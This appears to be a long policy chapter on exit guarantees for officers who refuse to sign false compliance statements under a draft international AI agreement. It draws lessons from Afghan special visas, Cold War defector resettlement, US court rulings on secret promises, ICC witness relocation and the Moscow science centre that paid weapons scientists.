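The visas for Afghans who worked for the United States come closer to an exit guarantee than the other routes do. The US government told people in advance that dangerous service would earn them a way out, and Congress put the promise into law. Applicants needed proof of their employment, approval from the embassy's leadership, an interview and security checks.

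The delays began long before the current ban. The government was supposed to process applications within nine months, but the International Refugee Assistance Project has been suing since 2018 over the government's failure to do so, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Might Send Afghan Refugees to Danger in Congo* (2026). Many applicants waited for years. An officer who has just defied a government couldn't safely wait even nine months at home.

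On 26 November 2025, an Afghan who had come through a separate evacuation programme shot two National Guard soldiers in Washington, killing one. The government halted Afghan immigration cases within hours, as Dawn's *Afghans say last path to safety shuts as US halts visas* (2025) reported. It later removed the travel ban's exemption for special visas. In February 2026 a judge ordered the State Department to resume work on embassy approvals. The government said it had resumed processing, but advocates called this a "ruse certain to result in blanket denials", according to WXXI News' *Trump administration still blocking Special Immigrant Visas, AfghanEvac says* (2026).

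By August the advocates seemed to have been right. KPBS's *Hundreds of thousands of Afghans shut out of US resettlement* (2026) reported that no Afghan passport holder had received a special visa since 1 January. More than 175,000 Afghans had embassy approval and at least 132,000 more were waiting for it, according to the advocacy group #AfghanEvac, which drew on government data. The group's president said every approved applicant who attended an interview was refused because of the ban.

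Leaving Afghanistan did not always secure a place in the United States either. In April about 1,100 people, including 400 children, were stuck at an American base in Qatar, where the State Department had flown them for final checks. Reason reported that officials had offered them money to go home and were discussing sending them to the Democratic Republic of Congo. *They fought for the U.S. in Afghanistan* (Bustillo, 2026) reported that even some Afghans already settled in the United States feared losing their green cards.

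This holds two warnings for an AI officer. Approval doesn't guarantee admission if another official must still issue a visa, and a stranger's crime can close the route to everyone with the same passport. Ordinary asylum can also be closed to a whole nationality. In the spring of 2026 the US government partly lifted a halt on asylum decisions but kept it for countries it considered high-risk, and more than 1.4 million cases were pending, according to VOA's Dari service. China could be added to such a list if its relations with the US broke down, which is just when a Chinese officer might need to leave.

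### Miroslav Medvid and the first official he met

A good legal route is no use if the first official sends the person back. On the evening of 24 October 1985, Miroslav Medvid, a Soviet sailor, jumped from a grain freighter near New Orleans and swam ashore. According to the Senate Subcommittee on Immigration and Refugee Policy's *The Miroslav Medvid Incident* (1986), a local jeweller drove him to the police, who couldn't understand him and passed him on to the harbour police. The harbour police called the Border Patrol, whose agents questioned him through an interpreter on the telephone.

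The interpreter later testified that Medvid had said yes, without hesitation, when she asked if he wanted political asylum. One of the agents testified that Medvid had said no and just didn't want to return to the ship. Immigration service procedures required agents to contact their superiors and the State Department about possible asylum seekers from communist countries, but these two agents didn't know that. By half past midnight, five and a half hours after he jumped, they had ordered him back. He jumped from the launch beside his ship and swam ashore again, but the ship's first mate and the shipping agents overpowered him, and Soviet sailors helped carry him back with his hands bound.

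American officials boarded the Soviet freighter that afternoon and found Medvid apparently sedated, with a bandaged arm. They eventually took him to a Coast Guard vessel and then a naval base to interview him again. He said repeatedly that he wanted to go home, and they let him go. The subcommittee judged the second round of interviews satisfactory and conclusive, though it accepted that his original wishes were unclear. Senator Gordon Humphrey argued that nobody should rely on what Medvid said after probable coercion. Humphrey's doubt seems reasonable, because Medvid had spent more than three days aboard the Soviet ship before the second round and his parents were still in the Soviet Union.

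The immigration service then required staff to report any case in which it was forcing a Soviet citizen to leave the country. A haven state could protect signers better because it would know their names beforehand. Border posts and embassies could keep a protected list and have an interpreter on call, and a rule could allow only senior officials to turn a listed person away.

### Granting the status before the refusal

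A government can't promise Lin ordinary asylum in advance, because a tribunal decides the claim afterwards, based on what Lin does and what Lin then has reason to fear. Grava arrived in the United States in 1991, and his case was still unresolved in 2000, when the court sent it back for another decision. The draft agreement's clause could be in force before Lin refuses, but its current wording would still require Lin to produce credible information to qualify.

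Of the existing American routes, only the 1949 power could plausibly be used in advance. Its wording does not require the person to have fled or supplied intelligence, so the three officials could approve a named signer before the first statement is due. However, they could change their minds, and entry under a CIA law would help the home government portray Lin as a spy. A new law could allow advance approval without involving the CIA. It should also exempt signers from later bans on their nationality and exempt their relatives from any numerical cap.

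Britain has granted status in advance on a much larger scale. Before Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, the British Nationality (Hong Kong) Act 1990 offered full citizenship to up to 50,000 heads of household, plus their spouses and young children. They did not have to leave Hong Kong to receive it. The purpose was to encourage people with important or sensitive jobs to stay by assuring them that they could leave later. China refused to recognise the citizenship, but a holder who got out could still live in Britain.

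Lin could use the same kind of security to stay in the job and refuse to sign. In the earlier model, the route out had four steps, each 95% likely to succeed, so Lin had an 81% chance of getting out. Lin needed more than 87.5%. If residence granted in advance guaranteed admission, the last step, the chance would rise to about 86%. Lin would still sign, but a small improvement at the border would then be enough for Lin to refuse.

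Holding another country's papers would also make a signer look disloyal, and a government could dismiss anyone who accepted them. The agreement could avoid singling people out by making the papers a condition of the post for signers in every country. The US government would then have to let signers at the largest American AI developers hold, for example, Swiss residence permits.

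## Resettlement and protection after arrival

A residence permit would let Lin stay in the haven state, but the family would still need money for rent, schooling for the children and protection from anyone who came after them. The United States has tried to provide these to defectors since the late 1940s, mostly through the CIA. By the 1980s the results were poor enough for the Senate to investigate.

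### A KGB colonel's first three years in America

Victor Gundarev ran security at the KGB's station in Athens when he offered to defect in January 1986. Wise (1989) interviewed him for more than five hours about what followed for *It's Cold Coming Out*. The CIA first asked him to stay in his post and spy, but he refused. On 14 February he picked up his seven-year-old son and the teacher he later married, called a number from a pay phone and met CIA officers in a suburb. The officers flew all three to a safehouse near Washington.

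Debriefing, the systematic questioning of a defector about everything they know, took several months. The CIA's counterintelligence staff then passed Gundarev to the agency's resettlement office, which gave him a new identity, moved the family to another city and paid him more than $30,000 a year.

By 1989 he was threatening to go back to Moscow. He complained that the CIA had taken more than two years to get his family green cards and Social Security numbers. It had also never given him papers to support a past under his new name, so he had no answer when an employer asked where he had worked. The agency replied that it had paid him a substantial amount and that he had rejected its efforts to find him a job. Lin would have the same trouble with a new name, and probably more, because an AI researcher's career depends on published work.

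Some defectors received far more money. Anatoly Bogaty, the KGB's acting chief in Morocco, got almost a million dollars, entrusted it to an adviser the CIA had recommended, and lost it in Houston property. Regular payments would have protected him better than a lump sum.

William Geimer, president of the Jamestown Foundation, a private organization that helped defectors, told Wise that the CIA's support depended on which of three groups a person fell into.

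| Group | Who belonged to it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "110s", after the law that admitted them | Mostly Soviet intelligence officers and people who had spied for the United States | Good pay, for life if necessary |
| "55s", half of 110 | Diplomats, military officers and government officials | Partial |
| Everyone else | Lesser officials, students, athletes and artists | "a hearty handshake" |

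According to Geimer, the CIA didn't tell the first group that it had committed to supporting them for life, and their uncertainty about the payments made them easier to control. An exit guarantee needs to be disclosed in advance, because a promise Lin hasn't heard of can't affect what Lin does on Friday.

### The 1987 hearings

Senator Sam Nunn chaired the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which held three days of hearings on defectors in October 1987. Two months earlier, he told the CIA's director that the vast majority of people fleeing communist countries fell outside the agency's remit (Nunn, 1987, *Letter to William H. Webster from Sam Nunn*). No other agency seemed responsible for them either. An internal CIA note about the invitation to testify described the agency as "only a bystander" to the private foundations that helped such people.

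The Christian Science Monitor's *US vacuum in handling Soviet defectors* reports that the subcommittee's staff concluded there was "a vacuum" in government programmes for identifying defectors and bringing them into public life. American officials never questioned some senior defectors, and others spent years doing odd jobs. The staff rejected the Soviet press's claim that America squeezed defectors like lemons and threw them away. Most defectors seemed to wish that they had been put to more use.

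Webster agreed that the vacuum existed. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors* reported his testimony that the CIA was responsible only for high-ranking defectors useful to national security, while immigration and State Department officials interviewed most of the rest. Doctors and professors often could not work in their fields because they lacked American credentials. The staff thought the failures were especially serious for scientists and other private citizens.

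Defectors who were useful for a while were not guaranteed support afterward. Andrey Sorokun, a Soviet graduate student who spoke three languages, defected in Japan in about 1983. The CIA debriefed him in Munich for four months and then, according to Wise, left him in Manhattan without money. He found a room in Spanish Harlem and a job washing dishes in a noodle restaurant.

A haven state that followed the CIA's rule would treat Lin according to what Lin could reveal. Lin might do well at first, because a division head knows how a leading developer trains its models. But an officer who kept the programme's secrets would get the same treatment as the students and athletes. Even an officer who talked would quickly become less valuable, because methods in the field go out of date within months.

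Tying support to information would also push officers who had only refused to sign a false statement into disclosing secrets. If Lin's rent depends on answering questions, Lin will probably answer them, and any relatives still in Hangzhou will become the family of someone who gave state secrets to foreigners. The haven state should therefore pay the same support whether or not Lin agrees to a debriefing. Paying it through an office with no connection to an intelligence agency would help.

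### Vitaly Yurchenko's three months

The hearings resulted from the case of Vitaly Yurchenko, who according to Wise ran KGB spying in North America. He defected in Rome in August 1985, and nobody doubted his intelligence value if the defection was real. Within two or three hours of reaching a Virginia safehouse, he told his questioners enough to start a hunt for two American traitors, one from the CIA and one from the National Security Agency, according to Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018).

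On 2 November he walked away from his CIA escort in a Georgetown restaurant. Two days later he said at a press conference at the Soviet embassy that the Americans had kidnapped him. He soon flew home. He also said that the CIA had offered him a contract worth $1 million at once and $62,500 a year, and if that is true, he did not lack money.

*Defectors*, a 1989 Los Angeles Times opinion essay, gives a plausible account of what went wrong. The CIA questioned him in English, which made him feel more out of place, and pressed him for operational detail. Officials told the press what he was saying while the questioning was still under way. His lover refused to join him in exile, and he missed his daughter and adopted son in Moscow, but his handlers seem to have noticed none of this.

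The escort let Yurchenko leave partly because the CIA had taken great care to respect defectors' civil rights since an earlier scandal. It had suspected Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, of being a Soviet plant, and had confined him for more than three years, much of the time in a concrete cell. Some people suspected that Yurchenko was a plant too. In Time's *The Spy Who Returned to the Cold*, Richard Helms, a former CIA director, asked whether a KGB chief would choose a man who knew all his agents for such a mission. Wise found that most counterintelligence officials believed Yurchenko was a real defector, though they had not settled the matter.

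Yurchenko's return embarrassed the CIA, but the agency could still check his information, and the National Security Agency employee went to prison for life. A refusal to sign gives a verifier much less evidence to check. If Lin flew home after three months and announced that foreign agents had forced the refusal, the verifier would have only a blank signature line and a witness who had disowned the refusal. The verifier could reduce that risk by recording a short statement, at the time of refusal, that the decision was Lin's own. The statement need not mention the secret programme.

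Moscow also tried to get defectors back. It usually invoked a consular agreement that gave each country access to its citizens, according to *Moscow Moves Rapidly In Defections to the U.S* (Blumenthal, 1985). A haven state should let Lin decide whether to meet officials from home. If Lin agrees, someone Lin trusts should be in the room.

The CIA improved its programme. By 1987 Webster had assigned many more officers to defectors. By 1989, Wise reported, the agency had increased the programme's budget, hired more staff who spoke the right languages, strengthened psychological counselling and set up an outside board to hear grievances. A former CIA officer who had worked with many defectors was optimistic about the changes, but Gundarev, who arrived three months after Yurchenko left, was still unhappy.

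The Jamestown Foundation had proposed bigger changes, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Defectors* (1986). It wanted an FBI-led team to take over resettlement, citizenship after two years instead of five to ten, and a government guarantee that each defector would earn as much as a mid-level civil servant. That was then between $26,381 and $34,292, or roughly $80,000 to $100,000 in 2026 dollars. Lin could plan around a fixed sum like this, whatever happened to Lin's value as a source.

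### How many came, returned or were satisfied

The number of defectors in the CIA's programme is secret. In the late 1980s a former head of the agency's clandestine service privately estimated it at about 750, including some who had arrived around the Second World War. Joseph Augustyn, who later ran the resettlement programme, told The Washington Times (2021) that it had "high hundreds" of open cases.

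A larger historical sample comes from a KGB wanted list of about 470 people who had defected between 1945 and 1969. An émigré organisation in West Germany obtained the list, and Krasnov, a professor who had himself fled a Soviet tour group in 1962, based a book on it. The list is useful for studying who left and when, but it is a poor guide to how many went back, because the KGB had little reason to keep looking for people it had caught, killed or persuaded to return.

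There is no reliable figure for the share of defectors who return home. Besides Yurchenko, the well-known cases include the journalist Oleg Bitov, who went home from Britain in 1984, and Stalin's daughter Svetlana Alliluyeva, who returned the same year and left again in 1986. Even if ten of the CIA's 750 had gone back, that would be only 1.3 per cent, and we would still know little about the other 740. Many may have been miserable and stayed because they expected prison or execution at home.

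The evidence on satisfaction is no better. The White House asked Jamestown to review the CIA's treatment of defectors after Yurchenko left, and most of those it interviewed complained about junior, untrained officers who didn't speak their language. Some said they had considered suicide or going home. U.S. News & World Report doesn't say how many people Jamestown interviewed or how it found them. Jamestown wanted to take resettlement away from the CIA, so unhappy defectors had more reason to talk to it than satisfied ones did.

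The hearings were probably biased in the same way. Three of the ten witnesses on the third day were Jamestown officers, according to the list in CIA's *Defector Hearings* (1987). A contented defector living under a false name would have had good reason not to testify. Augustyn's more favourable account has the opposite problem, because he ran the programme he describes. A haven state could get better evidence by having an outside body interview everyone it resettles each year, and by publishing the totals once there are enough people to hide individual answers.

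### Danger after arrival

Alexander Litvinenko, a former FSB officer, fled to Britain in 2000 and became a public critic of the Russian government. In November 2006 he drank tea laced with radioactive polonium at a London hotel and died three weeks later. A public inquiry concluded in 2016 that two Russians had poisoned him, probably under the FSB's direction and with President Putin's approval.

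Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, moved to England in a 2010 prisoner exchange and lived in Salisbury under his own name. In March 2018, Russian operatives put a nerve agent on his front door. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. The inquiry into her death reported in December 2025 that British officials had not made regular written assessments of the risk to Skripal. It also found that only a completely new identity would have been likely to prevent the attack.

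Maxim Kuzminov had something closer to an exit guarantee. Ukraine was publicly offering rewards to Russian pilots who brought over their aircraft when he flew a military helicopter there in August 2023. He received the promised $500,000 and new papers, but Ukraine could not protect him after he moved to Spain, reportedly against its advice. Gunmen killed him in the garage of his apartment building there in February 2024.

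All three men had done more than refuse. Litvinenko campaigned against the government, Skripal sold secrets, and Kuzminov handed over a helicopter on a flight in which two crew members died. A government would probably be less angry with an officer who had only refused to sign, but it could still attack that officer to frighten the remaining signers. Webster told the Senate that foreign agents sometimes harassed defectors by letter and telephone to discourage others from leaving.

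China has usually tried to bring people back. In 2017 Chinese officials flew the elderly father of Xu Jin, a former city official living in New Jersey, to the United States to urge his son to return. The next year two men left a note at Xu's house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign. Lin might find a visit from a frightened parent harder to resist than a stranger's threat.

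The risk to a particular officer is hard to estimate. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical attacks, detentions, deportations and similar acts by 48 governments against people abroad between 2014 and 2024. China was responsible for more than a fifth of them. But most of the targets were not defectors, and the count omits unreported incidents. The total also can't be turned into a rate, because no one knows how many people were at risk.

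Augustyn said the CIA had so far kept everyone in its care safe, despite some close calls. If none of 750 protected people had come to harm, the true risk over the same period could still be as high as 0.4 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. Russia released four men to the West in the 2010 exchange and later poisoned one of them, Skripal. That one in four figure is misleading too, because the exchange attracts attention mainly because he was poisoned. Lin's risk is probably well below one in four, and good protection might bring it close to 0.4 per cent.

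Small mistakes can reveal a hidden person. Russian agents nearly found Aleksandr Poteyev, who had helped expose a spy network in America, after he bought a Florida fishing licence in his real name. Augustyn said that every valuable Chinese defector handled by his centre had agreed to change identity. In 2001 Alexander Zaporozhsky, a former KGB colonel, ignored the CIA's warnings and flew to Moscow for a reunion. Police arrested him at the airport, and a court sentenced him to 18 years.

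A new identity would protect Lin best but require the most sacrifice. Lin would have to give up old friends and probably the profession too, since colleagues know Lin's face and way of working, and conference videos make it easy to match a photograph. The family should be able to choose between hiding and living openly with good locks, police contacts and regular reviews of the threat, and to change their minds later.

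### Promises that American courts won't enforce

Suppose Lin reaches the United States, and after five years an official stops the payments. Whether Lin could sue depends partly on Totten v. United States, a Supreme Court case about a Civil War spy's pay.

William Lloyd said that President Lincoln had hired him in July 1861 to go behind Confederate lines and report on troops and fortifications for $200 a month. He did the work, but the government paid only his expenses. After his death, the administrator of his estate sued for the unpaid salary. In *Totten v. United States* (1875), the Supreme Court accepted that Lincoln had the power to make such a contract but threw out the claim. The Court reasoned that both sides must have understood that they would never speak of the arrangement, and that a lawsuit would break the contract by revealing it.

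*Tenet v. Doe* (2005) applied this rule to a suit by two defectors, a married couple known as John and Jane Doe. They came from a country hostile to the United States, and John was one of its senior diplomats. By their account, they asked to defect, and CIA officers persuaded them to stay in place and spy first by promising that the agency would bring them to America and look after them financially and personally for the rest of their lives.

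The couple said they did as the agency asked. They moved to the Seattle area with new identities, and the CIA gave them a stipend, health care and education. It helped John get a job at a bank, then reduced the stipend as his salary rose and eventually stopped it. They said the agency had promised to resume support if he lost the job. He lost it after a merger in 1997 and couldn't find another, partly because the CIA restricted the work he could do. The agency refused to resume the payments. The couple appealed within the agency, including to a panel of former CIA officials, before going to court.

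A federal appeals court let the case continue. It thought *Totten* covered only claims for breach of contract, whereas the Does also argued that the CIA had denied them a fair procedure. They wanted a proper hearing as well as money. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that any claim that depends on proving a secret spying relationship must fail at the start, whatever the legal theory, because even a small chance of exposing such a relationship is too great. The Court also worried that former spies, real or pretended, could threaten publicity to make the CIA settle.

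The justices never decided whether the Does were telling the truth. A court may refuse to hear a defector's claim even if every detail is true, and an official who makes this kind of promise knows that.

*Totten* need not apply to an exit guarantee. Lin would be refusing to lie, not spying, and a public law could offer the same terms to every named signer, so a court would have no secret relationship to protect. If the CIA ran the scheme quietly, the government would have a much better chance of invoking *Totten*. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, wrote in *Tenet* that Congress could change the rule, and a guarantee law should do so explicitly.

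Publicity wouldn't remove every obstacle. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) concerned a publicly known contract for a stealth aircraft, but one side's defence depended on state secrets, and the Supreme Court granted neither side relief. If the haven state said it had cut off Lin because of classified intelligence, a court might refuse Lin relief too. American agencies also can't normally commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so an official's promise of lifelong support may not bind the government.

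Courts can help when the relationship is not secret, but they can take far too long for someone who needs to pay rent. In 1995 kidnappers held an informant for the US Drug Enforcement Administration in Colombia for months. The US Court of Federal Claims found that the agency had failed in its duty to protect her and awarded her about $1.1 million in 2014, 19 years after the kidnapping.

### The International Criminal Court's relocation agreements

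Lin would be less exposed to one government's change of mind if several governments shared the work. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, already asks states to take in endangered witnesses. A protection unit in its registry assesses each threat and moves a witness and close relatives abroad only as a last resort, because relocation is so disruptive.

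The court has no territory where it can settle people, so it negotiates general agreements with willing states, which then normally decide whether to accept each person. By around 2020 it had such agreements with roughly 20 of its more than 120 members, and it has repeatedly asked for more. Some witnesses need a country where they speak the language, or one far from the people they testified against, so there are fewer suitable places than the number of agreements suggests.

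Receiving states usually pay the costs themselves. In 2010 the court set up a special fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to cover them for states that are willing to take witnesses but can't afford to. This lets a rich country pay for resettlement in a poorer one. But the contributions could stop, and the fund doesn't oblige any state to accept a witness.

Three Congolese prisoners came to The Hague in 2011 to testify at the International Criminal Court, but no country had agreed to take them afterward. They said their evidence against President Joseph Kabila had put them in danger, and they applied for asylum in the Netherlands. The Dutch government and the court disagreed over who was responsible for them, and they stayed in detention for about three years. The Dutch courts rejected their claims, and the Netherlands sent them back to the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2014. Their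 case was harder than Lin's would be because they were suspects in serious crimes at home.

An AI agreement could copy the court's division of labour but would need firmer commitments. If ten states each reserved places for five families, they could cover all 50 signers from ten large developers. Each state would approve its list before the first statement was due and give up the right to reject a listed family later, except for a serious crime. The terms should be public, but each family's destination should stay secret.

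### Making a promise enforceable

A published contract, signed by an official with clear legal authority, would set out what the haven state owes. It should state how much income the family will receive and for how long, who pays for health care and schooling, and how often someone will review the family's safety. The Does had to rely on their memory of what CIA officers told them. With a written contract, Lin could show a lawyer the terms before refusing to sign a false compliance statement.

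The contract still needs money set aside in advance, because a state can ignore a judgment and most countries protect foreign governments' public property from seizure. The parties could deposit the money with a bank in a neutral country, which would pay when it received the verifier's certificate that Lin had not signed and proof that Lin had reached a haven state. The bank would not need to judge what Lin knew or why Lin refused. Banks already do something similar in international trade, where a letter of credit obliges them to pay once the seller presents the right papers.

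At $100,000 a year for ten years, each family would need $1 million, ignoring interest and inflation. A fund of $50 million would therefore cover all 50 signers, and that is a small sum for a group of governments. A $5 million fund would support only five families, so it would not cover everyone if a single illegal programme led a dozen officers to refuse in the same week. The payments would cover living costs but would not replace an AI executive's salary.

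The bank's own government could freeze the account, as European governments froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022. Splitting the money between two countries would reduce that risk. It would also help to use banks that do little business in the countries whose officers they may have to pay.

A second haven state makes default less damaging. In the earlier model, a one-in-three chance of default was enough to make the guarantee useless. If a second state with the same chance of default must take over when the first defaults, and the two defaults are independent, the chance that both default is one in nine. The expected loss from exile then falls from 30 to about 23, and Lin would refuse to sign given a 91 per cent chance of getting out. But two close allies might give way to the same threat from Beijing or Washington, and the calculation leaves out the misery of moving the children twice.

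Appeals should go to people who don't work for the office that cut the support. The CIA's panel of former officials was cheap and discreet, but the Does had little reason to consider it independent. If the verifier runs the fund, it will probably have immunity from national courts, like most international organisations. Many such bodies let their employees take disputes to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal in Geneva, and an AI agreement could give resettled officers a similar right. The tribunal could hear sensitive evidence in private, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the officer.

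Payments should continue until the tribunal decides. Otherwise an official could stop the money, wait a year and offer the family, by then in debt, half of what it was owed. The tribunal could also order a new review of the family's safety, but it could not ensure that the police protect them competently.

Lin couldn't test most of this before Friday. A tribunal that has never heard a case might be slow or timid, and a state that has never resettled an officer might do it badly. The money is easier to check because a lawyer could ask the bank whether it is there.

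## Replacement work and income

Lin could pay rent with money in a neutral bank but would still have nothing to do. A division head who leaves at 40 may have 25 years of work ahead, so an exit guarantee includes a pension and, where possible, a job.

Governments have tried before to use paid work to influence weapons specialists, most ambitiously through a centre that opened in Moscow in the 1990s. The notes to *Article IX*, another part of the draft superintelligence agreement, mention this centre. The centre is an awkward model for an exit guarantee because it mostly paid scientists to stay in their home countries, and their own government had to approve every project.

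### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons institutes could no longer pay their staff. PONARS Eurasia describes reports of nuclear physicists looking for work as tram drivers. In 1996 the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself after his employees had gone more than five months without wages. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons staff would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

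In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). Its main purpose was redirection, or paying weapons specialists to do civilian work, usually in their own country. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998), a favourable account of the centre's first years, reports that the Russian parliament refused to consider the agreement. The Russian government approved it anyway in late 1993, and the centre began work the following March.

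Scientists wrote a proposal listing their team's members and expertise, and a Russian agency had to approve it. The centre then checked the proposal and sent it to the funding governments. American officials reviewed its scientific merit, its fit with US policy and its possible military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the US Congress's audit office. A board that included Russia made the final decision by consensus.

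The Moscow centre paid wages directly into each scientist's bank account, tax-free. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Someone who worked the maximum of 220 days could earn up to $4,840 a year. By March 2001 the centre had received $283 million for projects, about 45 per cent of it from the United States, 35 per cent from the European Union and 13 per cent from Japan.

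By mid-1998 the centre had supported 21,000 scientists and engineers at nearly 300 institutes. In August 2010, President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave. By then the centre's work totalled more than 2,700 projects and $850 million in grants, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Russia's withdrawal took effect in July 2015, and the centre moved its head office to Astana, Kazakhstan.

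The centre still exists, but its work has changed. In 2016, according to the ISTC, it gave 1,129 scientists about $3.5 million in grants, or roughly $3,100 each. It now runs projects in areas such as biosecurity in Central Asia and the Caucasus (ISTC, 2025). Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* reported that a sister centre in Ukraine lost its largest funder in January 2026, when the US government ordered its own withdrawal from 66 international organisations.

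### Whether the grants changed anyone's mind

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure whether Western money made scientists less willing to work for hostile governments. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied.

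About a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's report of a lecture by Ball. The figure was 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among those without.

The grants may not have caused the whole difference. A scientist good enough to win one might also have had offers from Germany or California, and therefore had less reason to consider Tehran. Ball and Gerber found that Russian grants made no difference to scientists' willingness to go, which suggests talent was not the whole explanation. But Western grants may have paid more, or gone to people who already had friends abroad.

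The survey also missed the people who mattered most. Most of the scientists the ISTC supported had worked on nuclear weapons, but Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy did not let the researchers into its institutes. Participants with experience of weapons research were as willing to leave as the others. This is mildly reassuring, but nuclear weapons designers in closed cities might have answered differently.

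Saying one would consider a job is also very different from taking it. Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's first director, wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen (Schweitzer 2000, in *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower*). Most people who needed money evidently earned it legally.

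Official reviews were fairly positive about the centre's work but could establish less about its effects. The National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996) concluded that the centre had met its main aim of offering weapons scientists other work. About 12,500 people had received some salary from it, and its grants typically covered half of a researcher's time. The committee visited 13 institutes and found no evidence that the money was supporting military work. It judged the centre's efforts to help Russia move to a market economy much less successful.

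Five years later the GAO found that the centres in Moscow and Kyiv were following their own monitoring rules, but that those rules covered only the hours the centres paid for. About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters of them for 100 days or less. They could spend the rest of the year on research for their institutes, including nuclear weapons research in Russia.

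*Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, a later article from the Arms Control Association, makes the more damaging argument that the American programmes drifted from creating permanent civilian jobs to funding short research projects. Projects were easier to arrange, and officials could tell a sceptical Congress that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of experts, although the number of new jobs never exceeded a few thousand.

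The United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 trying to stop weapons expertise from spreading, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. If that created 3,000 jobs, each cost more than $400,000. This figure is a little unfair, because much of the money was only meant to tide people over. But a haven state could also mistake temporary support for lasting work if it counted officers placed in one-year fellowships without checking what happened to them in the second year.

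### When the government demands the lie

The Moscow centre worked because the Russian government wanted its scientists to have civilian work and was happy for foreigners to pay for it. In Lin's case, the government wants a false signature, so it would be very unlikely to approve a grant for an officer who had just refused to sign.

The Russian government used, or at least benefited from, its power over proposals in the area where other governments trusted it least. The GAO reported that four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal to the centre, so the State Department had no access to their senior scientists. A redirection scheme would probably miss a secret AI programme for the same reason.

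The two schemes also have different measures of success. Ball and Gerber counted a grant as useful if it made a scientist less willing to leave for certain countries, whereas an exit guarantee is supposed to make leaving possible. A cheating government could even use redirection to undermine the guarantee, by offering officers who had doubts a pleasant research post at home before the next statement was due.

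Most of the Russian scientists in the survey favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and respondents generally put Russia's interests above their own. An officer who felt they had deserted would still feel that way in a good job in Zurich.

Some of the centre's methods would still be useful. Paying individuals directly made it harder for an institute to take the money, and a haven state should likewise pay Lin rather than Lin's new employer. The centre's staff also visited each project at least once and interviewed scientists confidentially. Institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice and the interviews covered matters like timesheets, but they gave foreigners an ordinary reason to talk privately to people in sensitive jobs, a cover that Iraqi scientists never had.

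Redirecting researchers to civilian work might also help before anyone has to refuse. If an agreement closed part of Lin's laboratory, internationally funded civilian projects could keep its researchers employed, and a government that meant to comply would have good reason to approve the projects. Fewer people would depend on a secret programme for their income. Lin would still need somewhere to go if the programme went ahead.

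### Starting again abroad

Scientists on ISTC grants kept their homes, colleagues, language and reputations, while those who moved abroad often had to restart their careers in junior jobs. Eisner's *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists* describes people who had done classified military research in the Soviet Union and then come to the United States as refugees, immigrants or asylum seekers. They were looking for research and engineering jobs, and were willing to take entry-level ones to gain American experience and contacts.

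Eisner wanted Americans to help these scientists, and a few examples can't show how most of them fared. They had also arrived when American government and industrial laboratories were laying off their own scientists, as the National Research Council noted in 1996. An AI researcher would enter a much stronger market today, provided the agreement did not ban the work they were best at.

More recently, two members of Congress introduced a bill to bring top scientists out of Russia. It aimed to strengthen American science and weaken the Russian government, according to T-invariant's *Brains Won’t Drain Themselves*. A similar scheme for top scientists might suit Lin, but it would probably exclude a compliance manager who had refused to sign the same statement.

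### What an AI officer would give up

The Moscow centre was cheap because $22 a day was good money for a Russian physicist. AI officers are expensive to help because they are already well paid. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. Very few people get such offers, but even an ordinary senior employee at a leading developer may have millions of dollars in shares.

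Much of this pay arrives late because developers commonly grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over about four years. If Lin received $8 million in shares a year ago and a quarter of them have vested, leaving now would cost Lin $6 million plus any lost salary. In the earlier model, Lin suffered 20 units of harm from exile and 30 from signing. If losing the shares added 10 units to the harm from exile, Lin would have no reason to refuse to sign, even if certain of escaping.

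Some people will accept a large financial loss rather than sign. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and declined to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He expected to lose vested shares worth about $1.7 million, which was most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take the shares after journalists reported it, and he kept them. His case is only partly comparable, because he could go on living in California and the agreement concerned only his own silence.

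The Lin in Hangzhou might lose savings as well. China normally lets each citizen convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, so Lin could not quietly move a large sum abroad before the deadline, and the authorities could freeze whatever stayed behind. A haven state that replaced only Lin's salary might not cover the larger loss.

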